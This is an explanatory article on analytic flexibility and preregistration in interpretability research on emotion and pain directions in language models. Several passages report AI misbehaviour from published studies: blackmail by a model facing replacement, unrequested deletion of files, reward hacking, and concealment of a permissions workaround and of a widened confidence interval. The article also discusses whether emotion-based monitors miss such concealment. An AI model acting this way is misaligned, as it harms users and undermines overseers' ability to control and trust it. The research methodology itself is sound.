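# Preregistration and analytic flexibility in interpretability studies of psychological constructs

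## How researchers look for a psychological construct inside a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network, while most other evaluation of AI looks only at the output. Some interpretability studies look for psychological constructs, such as fear, deceptiveness or introspection, which researchers infer from several kinds of evidence because they cannot observe them directly. A research team has to choose texts, measurements and cut-offs, and at most steps more than one option is defensible. This set of defensible choices is called analytic flexibility. In the early 2010s psychologists showed that it can produce findings of effects that don't exist. One response was preregistration, which interpretability researchers have begun to adopt. Before seeing the relevant data, researchers record their predictions and analysis in a dated document that cannot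 be changed.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its own calculation. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes a text. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and computes 4,608 activations per token at each layer.

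Researchers can treat those 4,608 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. A direction, or vector, is a line in that space that they take to represent a concept. They usually compute it as a difference of means, which is the average of the activations over texts that contain the concept minus the average over texts that do not. To score a new text, they multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the products. The higher the total, the farther the text lies along the line.

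Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on labelled examples to read a property from activations. A probe may detect information that the network never uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built a rich catalogue of information present in networks, and they caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

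Researchers choose a concept before they look for a direction or train a probe, but a sparse autoencoder does not require one. It is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active units out of thousands. Each unit is called a latent, or a "feature" in many papers. The researcher names a latent after looking at the texts on which it is most active. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the technique worked on models with billions of parameters.

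Steering tests whether a direction affects the network's behaviour. While the network runs, the researcher either replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α the strength, or changes the value of a latent. The researcher then checks whether the output changes.

### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the work for a general audience. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the best guide to the details of the procedure. Hollowell rebuilt it for Gemma 2 27B and recorded which settings the original team did and did not disclose.

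The team began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each one. The model wrote twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 everyday topics, 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensation, dialogue or circumstance. By this point, the team had already chosen which emotion words and topics to use, which words to ban, and to have a model write the stories.

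They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. For each story, they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotional content should have become clear. Other researchers might have started at the 20th token or used only the last one. "About two-thirds" can also refer to more than one layer. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the work to six Gemma 2 models. The smallest size had 26 layers, and two-thirds of 26 is 17.33. Hollowell chose layer 17 in advance and named layer 18 as a check.

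The team then computed a direction for each emotion by taking the mean activation over its stories and subtracting the grand mean over all 171 emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction. The baseline was another choice, and the team could have subtracted the mean activation over neutral texts instead.

This subtraction leaves some unwanted material in the vectors, so the team cleaned them further. They collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked in descending order. They then removed from every emotion vector the top components that together accounted for 50% of the variance in the neutral text. The team was free to choose both the neutral dialogues and the 50% threshold. Hollowell found that the same step removed 18% of the vectors'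 raw variance in Gemma.

The team then asked whether the arrangement of the 171 clean vectors resembles the one psychologists find in people. Human judgements of emotion words vary mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated or excited the person feeling it is). The first principal component of the vectors accounted for about 27% of their variance and the second for about 14%. A 1977 study by James Russell and Albert Mehrabian provided human ratings for 45 of the words. Position on the first component correlated with rated valence at *r* = .81, and position on the second with rated arousal at *r* = .66, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

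That comparison also requires researchers to choose which set of human ratings to use and whether to compute the components from all 171 vectors or only from the 45 that have ratings. The second choice affected Hollowell's result on Gemma. With the full set, Hollowell obtained an arousal correlation of .67, almost exactly the original figure, but when the components were computed from the 45 rated words alone, arousal no longer corresponded to the second component. Hollowell therefore did not count arousal as replicated.

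The last step was steering. Anthropic reports that adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model processed one of 64 possible activities made the model more likely to prefer that activity. In one test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether a language model feels anything. Researchers also have to make choices when steering, chiefly which vectors to try and how strongly to apply them.

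Analytic flexibility does not make the valence result suspect. Hollowell's Gemma vectors gave a valence correlation of .72. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) made different choices at several steps and still reached .76 and .83 on two other open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Those two figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best from a scan of nearly every layer. Correlations for arousal were lower, up to .45 when one model had written the stories and no higher than .21 when the other had.

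### How choices produce findings

The standard demonstration of the problem is *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which named it "researcher degrees of freedom". The paper truthfully reported an experiment, analysed with a legitimate test, in which 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. In the analysis, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard the instrumental (*p* = .040). A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and by convention a value below .05 counts as significant.

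The researchers then disclosed their full procedure. They had tested 34 people and included a third song, which the first report left out. They had also collected a dozen measures, checked for significance after roughly every ten participants, and adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, the *p*-value was .33.

They simulated data with no effect and gave an imaginary researcher four freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after a first look at the data, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%. All four together raised it to 60.7%.

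Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. When no effect exists, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly giving a nonsignificant result. The chance that twenty independent tests all do so is .95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

That calculation holds only if the tests are independent, and analyses of the same data rarely are. Twenty analyses that always agreed would amount to a single test, and the chance of a false positive would drop back to 5%. If they agreed only partly, the chance would fall between 5% and the figure for independent tests. Simmons and colleagues described a hypothetical researcher who ran three tests, one on each of two correlated measures and one on their average. The false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. Analyses of a network can overlap much more. The arrangement of Hollowell's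 emotion vectors was nearly identical from layer 27 to layer 34 of Gemma, so running eight analyses across those layers barely raises the chance of a false positive above that of one analysis, while choosing between two sets of stories raises it more.

When there is no real effect, one in twenty tests at the 5% level will be falsely positive on average, whether or not the tests are correlated. But when tests are correlated, their false positives tend to occur together. A team that finds its effect at layer 30, and then at layers 29 and 31, may therefore mistake one chance result for independent confirmation.

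Many interpretability papers report a correlation or a success rate without a *p*-value, but selecting the best of several results inflates these numbers too. With 45 emotion words and no true relation to human ratings, correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about .15, and the largest of twenty independent ones averages about .28. Selection alone could therefore produce a correlation of .3 reported at the best layer, though a valence correlation of .81 is far too large to explain this way.

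In *The garden of forking paths*, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013) argued that analytic flexibility is a problem even for researchers who do not p-hack, which means running many analyses and reporting the best. They write a test result as *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for all the analytic choices. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing *y*, while one who p-hacks computes *T* for many values of φ and keeps the most favourable result. Gelman and Loken were concerned with a case in between, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different.

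Suppose a team averages activations from the 50th token onward, sees the pattern it expects for fear, and writes the paper after running only that analysis. If the pattern had been missing, the team could have reasonably decided that fear takes longer than 50 tokens to build up in a story, and started from the 100th instead. Because the analysis could have changed with the data, the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay at 5%, even though the team didn't try several analyses in search of a positive result.

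A *p*-value depends on what would have happened with other data, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what the researcher would have done with those data. It may seem unfair to fault people for analyses they never ran, and Gelman and Loken concede that such criticism sounds odd.

Researchers can adjust their hypothesis as well as their analysis. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means choosing or developing a hypothesis to fit data one has already seen. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* traces the term to a 1998 paper by Norbert Kerr and notes that methodologists still dispute how much harm the practice does. Finding a hypothesis in data is a legitimate aim of exploratory research. It becomes a problem when researchers present that work as confirmatory, because confirmatory research tests a fixed hypothesis on data that did not suggest it.

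### Why interpretability is exposed

Unlike psychologists, interpretability researchers do not have to recruit participants. Hollowell's entire replication used about 30 hours of computing on a graphics processor, most of it for a single pass over the stories, and the later analyses of the vectors' geometry needed no graphics processor. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes a more general point about behavioural experiments on language models. These experiments leave researchers many choices, as studies of people do, but each new attempt takes little time or money. Machine-learning benchmarks are also quick and inexpensive to rerun, but their test sets and metrics are fixed. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse.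 Vaccaro's experiments did not look inside the models. Studies that do are also quick and inexpensive to repeat, and they involve further choices.

Researchers also have far more places to look inside a network. Each of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers outputs 4,608 numbers per token, for a total of 211,968, and any direction in any layer's activation space is a candidate. A sparse autoencoder adds thousands of latents.

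Researchers have no settled method for studying emotion vectors that would limit their choices, as there is in fields where everyone handles outliers the same way. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, also studied emotion vectors in the same year as Sofroniew's team and van der Ben's team, but used different settings at almost every step.

| Choice | Sofroniew and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues | Jeong |
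|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 171 | 171 | 21, including "neutral" |
| Texts per emotion | 1,200 stories | 9 stories from each of two models | Several short passages |
| Tokens | Average from the 50th onward | Average of all | Last one only |
| Layer | About two-thirds through | Nearly all, with the peak reported | Where the emotions lie furthest apart |
| Correction | Subtract grand mean, remove neutral components | Remove neutral components | Subtract grand mean |
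| Yardstick | Russell and Mehrabian ratings | A later lexicon of word ratings | Other models |

Jeong measured how much such differences matter in two models, using a variant of the method that extracts vectors while the model generates text. Changing eight settings, including the number of prompts, the token position and the layer, cut the agreement between two sets of vectors from the same model to a rank correlation of about .02 to .03. In the main study, which used one pipeline throughout, agreement among five model families was .74 to .92. The two comparisons use different extraction methods, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, two teams studying the same model with different pipelines could get results that differ more than one team's results for two models.

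The last source of exposure is the construct's name. A word like "anger" carries many everyday expectations, and many different results will satisfy some of them. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. An angry person might do either. Turning down the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which Anthropic likened to a loss of hesitation. If blackmail had decreased instead, a researcher could have said that a less nervous agent feels less threatened and has less reason to lash out. Gelman and Loken call this a "one-to-many mapping from scientific to statistical hypotheses". The predictions for "desperate" and "calm" are less flexible, because it is hard to see why desperation would make blackmail rarer.

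Interpretability has no common standard for deciding which of these results count as successes. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise, and warns that many findings rest on small sets of examples, which may be cherry-picked. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformer networks, concludes that unless researchers set a numerical threshold before the analysis, a sceptical reader cannot tell a real mechanism from an explanation fitted to noise.

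## Defining the construct and writing the prompts

A research team has to decide what would count as the construct before it writes any prompts. Psychology offers no agreed definition. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) describes researchers who insist on "affective state" for what their colleagues call an emotion. In a language model, "fear" could mean a representation of the concept, a state that changes the model's behaviour the way fear changes a person's, or a feeling. A team can show that a model represents the concept without showing that it has the state or the feeling.

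Sofroniew's team at Anthropic defined "functional emotions" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes the team's advice to read its results as evidence about those representations and their influence on behaviour, not as evidence of feeling. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) chose a narrower construct. Pain had to be distinct from fear, anger, sadness and general unpleasantness, and the model had to represent it as happening now and "to me". With a definition like this, a team can work out which control texts it needs, because it can test each excluded state separately. A team that settles its definition after looking at the activations can fit the definition to whatever it found.

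### How a prompt set can build in the answer

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the texts with the construct and the comparison texts. The most obvious example is the emotion word. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that a probe that responds to "I am absolutely furious about this" may have detected anger or only the word "furious". Keeman counts Anthropic's stories among the materials with this flaw, which is a little unfair, since the prompt banned the word for each story's emotion.

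A model told not to name the emotion may do so anyway. One independent researcher gave the same prompt to a much smaller model and discarded 493 of 1,300 texts, nearly all for naming an emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the remaining stories and showed that even those that obey the ban contain plenty of clues. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate", for example, is about a man who has lost his job and been left by his wife, and who faces arrest. Barenholtz picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time using only averages of fixed word vectors, with no language model reading the stories. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

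Story topics can leak into a vector in the same way. If most of the anger stories are about money and most of the grief stories are set in hospitals, the "anger" vector may represent money instead. Sofroniew's team largely prevented this by using the same 100 topics for every emotion. The writer's style is harder to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories that the team used to extract the same model's emotion vectors, and the team cautioned that such vectors may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, how well the vectors matched human ratings of arousal depended on which model had written the stories.

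Small details of wording give a team further freedom. Tagliabue and colleagues tried three endings for their sentences (nothing, "I feel" and "I feel:") and kept the last because it separated pain from the controls most clearly. They note that their fear and sadness directions used the same ending and behaved differently, which rules out the ending as the whole explanation. However, the separation they report still comes from the most favourable of the three versions.

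The comparison texts matter as much as the texts about the construct. Researchers measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a pain direction by subtracting the mean of control sentences that included fear and negative emotion, which removed much of its overlap with both. The resulting cosines of .12 with fear and .21 with negative emotion made pain look distinctive, but they rose to .58 and .77 when the researchers measured every direction against neutral sentences instead. They disclosed this in a revised version of the paper. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports an odder result for Llama-3.1-8B, in which the pain direction lay closer to joy (.24) than to anger (.16), probably because computing the pain direction involves subtracting angry sentences but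 not joyful ones.

### Emotions or situations

A story about a desperate character has to put that character in a desperate situation, and banning words from the story does not remove the situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) builds on this point and sets out two hypotheses that both fit the published results on emotion vectors.

The functional-emotions hypothesis holds that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behavior. When its options run out, something like desperation would push it towards extreme measures. The situational-context hypothesis holds that the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is to be watched, how many actions remain open and whether their consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from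 emotion stories partly aligns with these features. The 171 vectors would then be a projection of a richer structure onto axes that researchers chose, and they would miss anything orthogonal to all of them. Steering would still work wherever the emotion and the situation occur together, so successful steering cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

Peiris draws most of the evidence from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations with emotion vectors, sparse autoencoder latents and an "activation verbaliser", a version of the model trained to describe activations in plain language. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions may include made-up details.

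In one experiment, Anthropic cut real coding transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and had the model continue from there. Steering with vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for unpleasant emotions and for personality traits such as rigour made them less likely. Peiris notes that paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism a trait, and that their shared effect is easier to explain if both put the model into a context that calls for care.

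The "desperate" vector, by contrast, rose as the model repeatedly failed a task and fell once it found a way through, even if that way was a reward hack, a trick that satisfies the test without doing the task. In one episode, vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof of something unprovable. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors track whether the model has a path forward. She also notes that in Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking without visible desperation in the output, while steering away from "calm" increased both reward hacking and capitalised outbursts.

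Anthropic also described two episodes of strategic concealment. In one the model hid a permissions workaround with code that erased itself, and in the other it widened a confidence interval so as not to look suspicious. For these episodes the system card gives no emotion-vector results. Peiris tabulated what Anthropic reported for each kind of episode:

| Episodes | Emotion vectors | Latents | Activation verbaliser |
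|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Steering and correlations | Reported | Reported |
| Steering with latents for transgressive actions | Not reported | Steering | Not reported |
| Concealing a permissions workaround | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Widening a confidence interval | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Task failure followed by reward hacking | Change over time | Not reported | Not reported |

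The gaps do not necessarily reflect an intent to mislead, and Peiris acknowledges that Anthropic may have run emotion vectors on the concealment episodes without publishing the results. But readers cannot tell whether a missing result means that nobody tried the instrument or that it found nothing. If a team reports emotion vectors only where they respond, and does the same with latents, both instruments will seem more reliable than they are.

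Peiris proposes several tests to fill the gaps. Anthropic could run the emotion vectors on the concealment episodes. If they stayed flat while latents for concealment were strongly active, the structure that matters for safety would lie outside the emotion vectors. The permissions episode would allow a sharper test, because the verbaliser's output described "escalating excitement" while the model built its exploit but used purely strategic language while the model hid it. Peiris expects functional emotions to persist through both phases and vectors that merely reflect the situation to go flat in the second. Anthropic could also run latents on the task-failure episodes. If latents for reward hacking became active before or together with the "desperate" vector, desperation would look like a correlate of the hack rather than its cause. Without any new episodes, Anthropic could compute the cosine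 between the concealment latents and their nearest emotion vectors, which it reported as about .13 for a latent for unsafe code.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) collects the evidence that defenders of the functional-emotions reading can offer in reply. The vectors generalise across varied contexts, the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and steering changes both preferences and misbehaviour. Two people in one conversation share much of their situation, so if the vectors represented situations instead, the model would also have to represent each person's situation separately.

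Some of Peiris's evidence is also weaker than it looks. People feel satisfied with wrong proofs they believe, and desperate people can act with composure. It also isn't strange for cheerfulness to encourage haste and desperation to encourage cheating. Peiris anticipates this last reply and objects that a hypothesis that assigns a different emotion to each misdeed is hard to falsify. The objection is fair, but it applies to the other side too, because almost any transcript can be read after the fact as showing an agent with a clear path or an agent with narrowing options.

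The most basic reply is that emotions are themselves responses to situations. In appraisal theory, emotions arise from a person's evaluation of events, including whether the events matter to the person's goals and whether the person can control them. On that view, a representation of options running out is part of desperation, so the two hypotheses overlap.

The proposed cross-check therefore addresses a narrower question than Peiris's title suggests. If emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment, that would show that a safety monitor built on them misses some of the worst behaviour, but not that the "desperate" vector tracks something other than desperation when the model fails a task. Anthropic also describes its vectors as fairly local, reflecting the current context and upcoming text, so its version of the hypothesis does not clearly predict that they persist from one phase to the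 next.

### Controls, matched texts and counterexamples

Better texts can rule out some of the alternatives in advance. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences, twenty in each of ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain: physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive. The other five each share one property with pain but lack pain: fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world, bodily sensations that do not hurt (such as a weighted blanket) and neutral statements. The team later added separate sets for sadness, intense pleasant experiences, everyday facts and numbness. The numbness sentences describe injuries but state that the person feels no pain.

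They extracted directions from 25 open models and measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, where .5 is chance. On sentences not used to calculate the directions, AUC ranged from .91 to 1.00 for naturally worded sentences and from .85 to .94 for templated ones. On a standardised scale, pain sentences scored between about +0.7 and +0.9, while numb sentences, which describe injury without pain, scored between −0.4 and +0.3. Most of the signal therefore disappears when the pain is removed, so the direction probably doesn't track injury alone. But numb sentences scored above every other control set in all 25 models, so injury contributes something.

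The controls also exposed a confound in the team's test of whether the pain direction concerns the model itself. In 420 short conversations, the pain score was +0.43 for harm aimed at the model and −0.60 for a user's suffering, while the fear score showed the opposite pattern. But the two sets of conversations also differed in content, since the harm included insults and gaslighting, while the suffering involved grief, illness and abuse. The team then got better evidence by rewriting 60 of the harm scenarios so that users aimed nearly the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". For insults, the pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12, while the fear score fell only from +0.59 to +0.38.

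Control directions are also useful in steering, but the result depends on which comparison a team reports. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose to delete a user's photos rather than turn on a desk lamp 83% of the time when steered with the pain vector, and 10% of the time when steered with the sadness vector. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the figures were 75% and 59%, and in the 72-billion-parameter version they were 51% and 54%. A team that had run only the last comparison would have concluded that the two vectors have the same effect.

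Keeman's AIPsy-Affect addresses the problem of emotion words with 480 short texts. Of these, 192 evoke one of eight emotions through events alone, with four texts for each emotion in each of six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure. The range matters because with only three kinds of situation, a latent that responds to financial betrayal could be mistaken for an emotion latent. Each of these 192 texts has a neutral twin with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one pair, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawals; in the neutral version, the fund has grown by four per cent. Another 48 texts describe milder versions of the events. The last 48 are vivid scenes without human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass, which help separate emotion from rich description.

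Keeman tested probes on six models with an earlier, smaller set of such texts. The probes distinguished emotional texts from neutral ones perfectly, and their accuracy at naming which of the eight emotions was present was only 1% to 7% lower than on texts containing emotion words. Keyword detection cannot explain those results. The validation of the new set is less convincing. An off-the-shelf emotion classifier rated the emotional texts as more emotional than their twins (.44 against .24) but named the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected by chance. Keeman concludes that the emotion lies in the situation, not the vocabulary. The low accuracy could also mean that some texts do not clearly convey the intended emotion, or that the classifier's seven categories fit Keeman's eight badly. One psychologist wrote all the texts and the validation relied on software, so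 ratings from human readers would help to decide between these explanations.

AIPsy-Affect also does not answer Peiris's question, because the twins differ in their situations. A test would keep the situation the same and change the emotion. For example, two characters could be trapped in the same way, with the same options and the same person watching, but one is frantic and the other resigned. A vector's activation should differ between the two characters if it represents emotion, but not if it represents constraints.

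A team can also start with an existing label and try to falsify it. Ma, Liang and colleagues did this for latents that appear to encode reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026). For each model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They defined a reasoning latent as one that should not activate on ordinary text merely because it contains phrases typical of reasoning, and should still activate when reasoning is paraphrased with its logic intact.

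They first inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent, such as "Wait" or "Let", into ordinary text. Activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations in between 45% and 90% of the latents. For 248 of the latents that passed, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. These were ordinary texts meant to push the latent above half its maximum on the original reasoning texts, and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it below a twentieth of that maximum. One ordinary text was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". None of the 248 latents met the definition.

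Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is *h* = *a**v*₁ + *b**g*, where *v*₁ is a recurring cue such as the word "wait" and *g* is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over *k* − 1 other directions. The component in each of those directions is only about *b*/√(*k* − 1). A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty λ on activity, which in this simplified model sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. As *k* grows, the penalty removes the varied part but leaves the cue.

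Attempts at falsification also involve analytic flexibility. Ma and colleagues inserted tokens in several ways and classified each latent by the strongest effect, which raises the number that fail. If only large effects (at least 0.8 standard deviations) count, between 23% and 66% of latents fail across their main analyses. The counterexample test is also strict, and running it on latents whose meaning nobody disputes would show whether any latent can pass. The result concerns single latents, so reasoning could still be spread across many. Emotion researchers could use both tests, for instance by inserting "trembling" into a recipe and by paraphrasing a frightening story to remove the usual fear words.

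### What a theory of emotion predicts

A team can use texts about frightened characters to find a fear vector, but these texts only show which direction is associated with them. The team needs a theory of fear to predict what the vector should do. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions have two functions, to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person processes information in response. If so, fear should narrow attention to threats, speed up decisions about them and last about as long as the episode that caused it. A team could steer a model with the fear vector and measure whether its attention concentrates on threatening words, whether it deliberates less before acting and whether the effect outlasts the frightening passage.

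The interpreting function also gives predictions. *CAREBench* (2026) tests language models by changing what an event means for a person and comparing the shift in the model's emotion ratings with the shift in human ratings. The two shifts agreed most when the change concerned whether the event mattered to the person and suited their goals, as appraisal theory predicts. This is evidence about the models' answers, but a team could make the same changes while recording an emotion vector.

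In a language model, the weight that each token gives to earlier tokens depends on the activations, so a vector could change what the network attends to without changing its structure. This weakens Goldenberg and Gross's argument that Claude's vectors do not reorganise processing, which rests on the network performing the same fixed sequence of computations on every pass. There is a hint of such an effect in Anthropic's work on destructive actions, where the representations that mattered most were those that increased or reduced deliberation before the model acted. Persistence is a harder criterion for the vectors to meet, because Anthropic describes them as local.

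The choice of theory can also reverse the meaning of a result. Sofroniew's team treated a vector that stays consistent across contexts as support for its claim. Goldenberg and Gross cite a review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent pattern of regional activity for each emotion, and to them a uniform fear vector looks like the learned meaning of a word. Unless a team says beforehand whether it expects a consistent or a varying pattern, it can count either as a success.

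The pain study shows how this can happen even in careful work. Pain normally motivates attempts to end it, so Tagliabue and colleagues offered the steered model a button that "relieves your pain" and another that did nothing. The model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering and 81% with a random vector. The team plainly reports this as a difference between the state and pain, then suggests that the vector may correspond to passive coping, the despair of animals that cannot escape a shock. That is a reasonable hypothesis for a new experiment, which the team calls for, but a theory that allows both escape and despair would have fit either result.

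### Choosing a name

A team can compute a direction from any set of texts with something in common, and the team chooses its name. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* includes directions for the ocean, bread and music. Stories about hungry characters would produce a "hungry" direction, but the calculation wouldn't show whether hunger counts as an emotion.

Tagliabue and colleagues say that what they call pain is close to what people ordinarily call suffering. The name has some support, since the direction promotes the word "pain" and its Dutch, French and German equivalents in the model's vocabulary. But steering with it produced statements such as "I am a failure" and almost no bodily language. Conversations in which a user describes physical pain scored lowest of 21 categories, below casual chat. "Worthlessness" would fit these results about as well, and readers might draw different conclusions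 about a model's welfare from a paper on the worthlessness axis. Labels on latents can mislead too. Of seven latents labelled as pain, only one became active in any of the team's fifteen comparisons, and it did so in at most two. A team could test its label by asking people who have not seen the prompts to name what the highest-scoring texts and the steered outputs have in common.

### What a reviewer should ask for

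A reviewer should ask the team to rebuild its direction from at least one other set of texts, preferably by a different writer, and to report how well the two directions agree. The agreement should hold under more than one baseline, because a single figure can depend heavily on the baseline used. The two pain directions, one from templated sentences and one from natural sentences, had a cosine of .60 under the original recipe and .92 with neutral sentences as the baseline for both.

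The reviewer should also ask for results on texts without emotion words, how many texts contained emotion words despite the ban, and what the team did with those texts. If the claim is about an emotion rather than a situation, some texts should keep the situation the same and change the emotion.

For the instruments, the team can supply a table like Peiris's that lists every instrument it ran on every episode, with separate entries for "not run" and "found nothing". Anthropic came close to this for an episode in which Mythos Preview deleted a test file. On roughly 10% of the tokens, the verbaliser indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge it, but no latent for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic reported both results and its reasoning, so readers can assess its judgement. It was inclined to trust the verbaliser because the signal appeared over so many tokens,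 and it suspected that the latent was missing because of limitations in its sparse autoencoders, which may have been too small to learn it.

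## Choosing the layer, the steering strength and the threshold for success

Once a team has its texts, it has to decide which layer to read, how strongly to steer and what result will count as a success. The layers and strengths form a grid, with one cell for each combination. Running the whole grid takes little compute, so reporting the best cell is tempting.

### Why the best cell overstates the effect

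The success rate a team measures in a cell is the true rate plus random error that averages zero. The highest measured rate in the grid is at least as high as the rate measured in the truly best cell. So, on average, the highest measured rate is at least as high as the best true rate, and it is higher whenever chance can lift another cell above the truly best one.

If ten cells all have a true success rate of 15%, with 50 independent trials in each, the measured rates scatter around 15% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten averages about 23%. With 5,000 trials in each cell, the highest would average less than 16%. Overlap between neighbouring layers also reduces the excess over the true rate.

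A second problem, which more trials do not solve, is choosing which success rate to report. If steering works in 60% of trials in one cell and never in the other 39, "60%" and "1.5% on average" are both accurate but give very different impressions of the model.

A team can avoid the inflation by fixing a rule for choosing the layer before it sees any results. It can also use a validation split, choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting the result on another, or average over a band of layers it named in advance. However, a fixed rule may select an unrepresentative layer, a split needs more data, and an average dilutes an effect confined to a few layers.

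### A difference of one layer

To compare the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell chose the layer in each by a fixed rule, multiplying the number of layers by two-thirds and rounding. The rule gives layer 31 for the models with 27 billion parameters (27B) and layer 17 for those with 2 billion (2B). Layer 18 was the registered check for the 2B models.

Hollowell tested whether larger models represent arousal more clearly. In the base models (those without instruction tuning), the correlation between the second principal component and human arousal ratings rose from .499 at 2B to .668 at 27B. The increase, .168 when calculated from the unrounded correlations, exceeded the minimum effect size of .15 that Hollowell had set in advance. It was not significant on the registered test (*p* = .237), but that test treated the two correlations as if they came from different words, when both used the same 45.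 Hollowell then ran an unregistered test that repeatedly resampled the 45 words and recomputed both correlations each time, which gave a *p*-value of about .00001. These results alone would have given good reason to believe that larger models represent arousal more clearly.

Reading the smaller model one layer later removed nearly all of the rise:

| Layer read in the 2B model | Arousal correlation, 2B base | Arousal correlation, 27B base | Rise in base models | Rise in instruction-tuned models |
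|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | .499 | .668 | .168 | .215 |
| 18 | .656 | .668 | .012 | .119 |

With layer 18, the *p*-value from the redrawn words went from .00001 to .50 in the base models. In the tuned models it stayed low, at .0004, although the rise fell below the floor. Neither *p*-value for the base models is a mistake, because redrawing the words shows only how much the result depends on the words, and the layer stayed the same in every draw. A very small *p*-value can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice that the calculation never varied.

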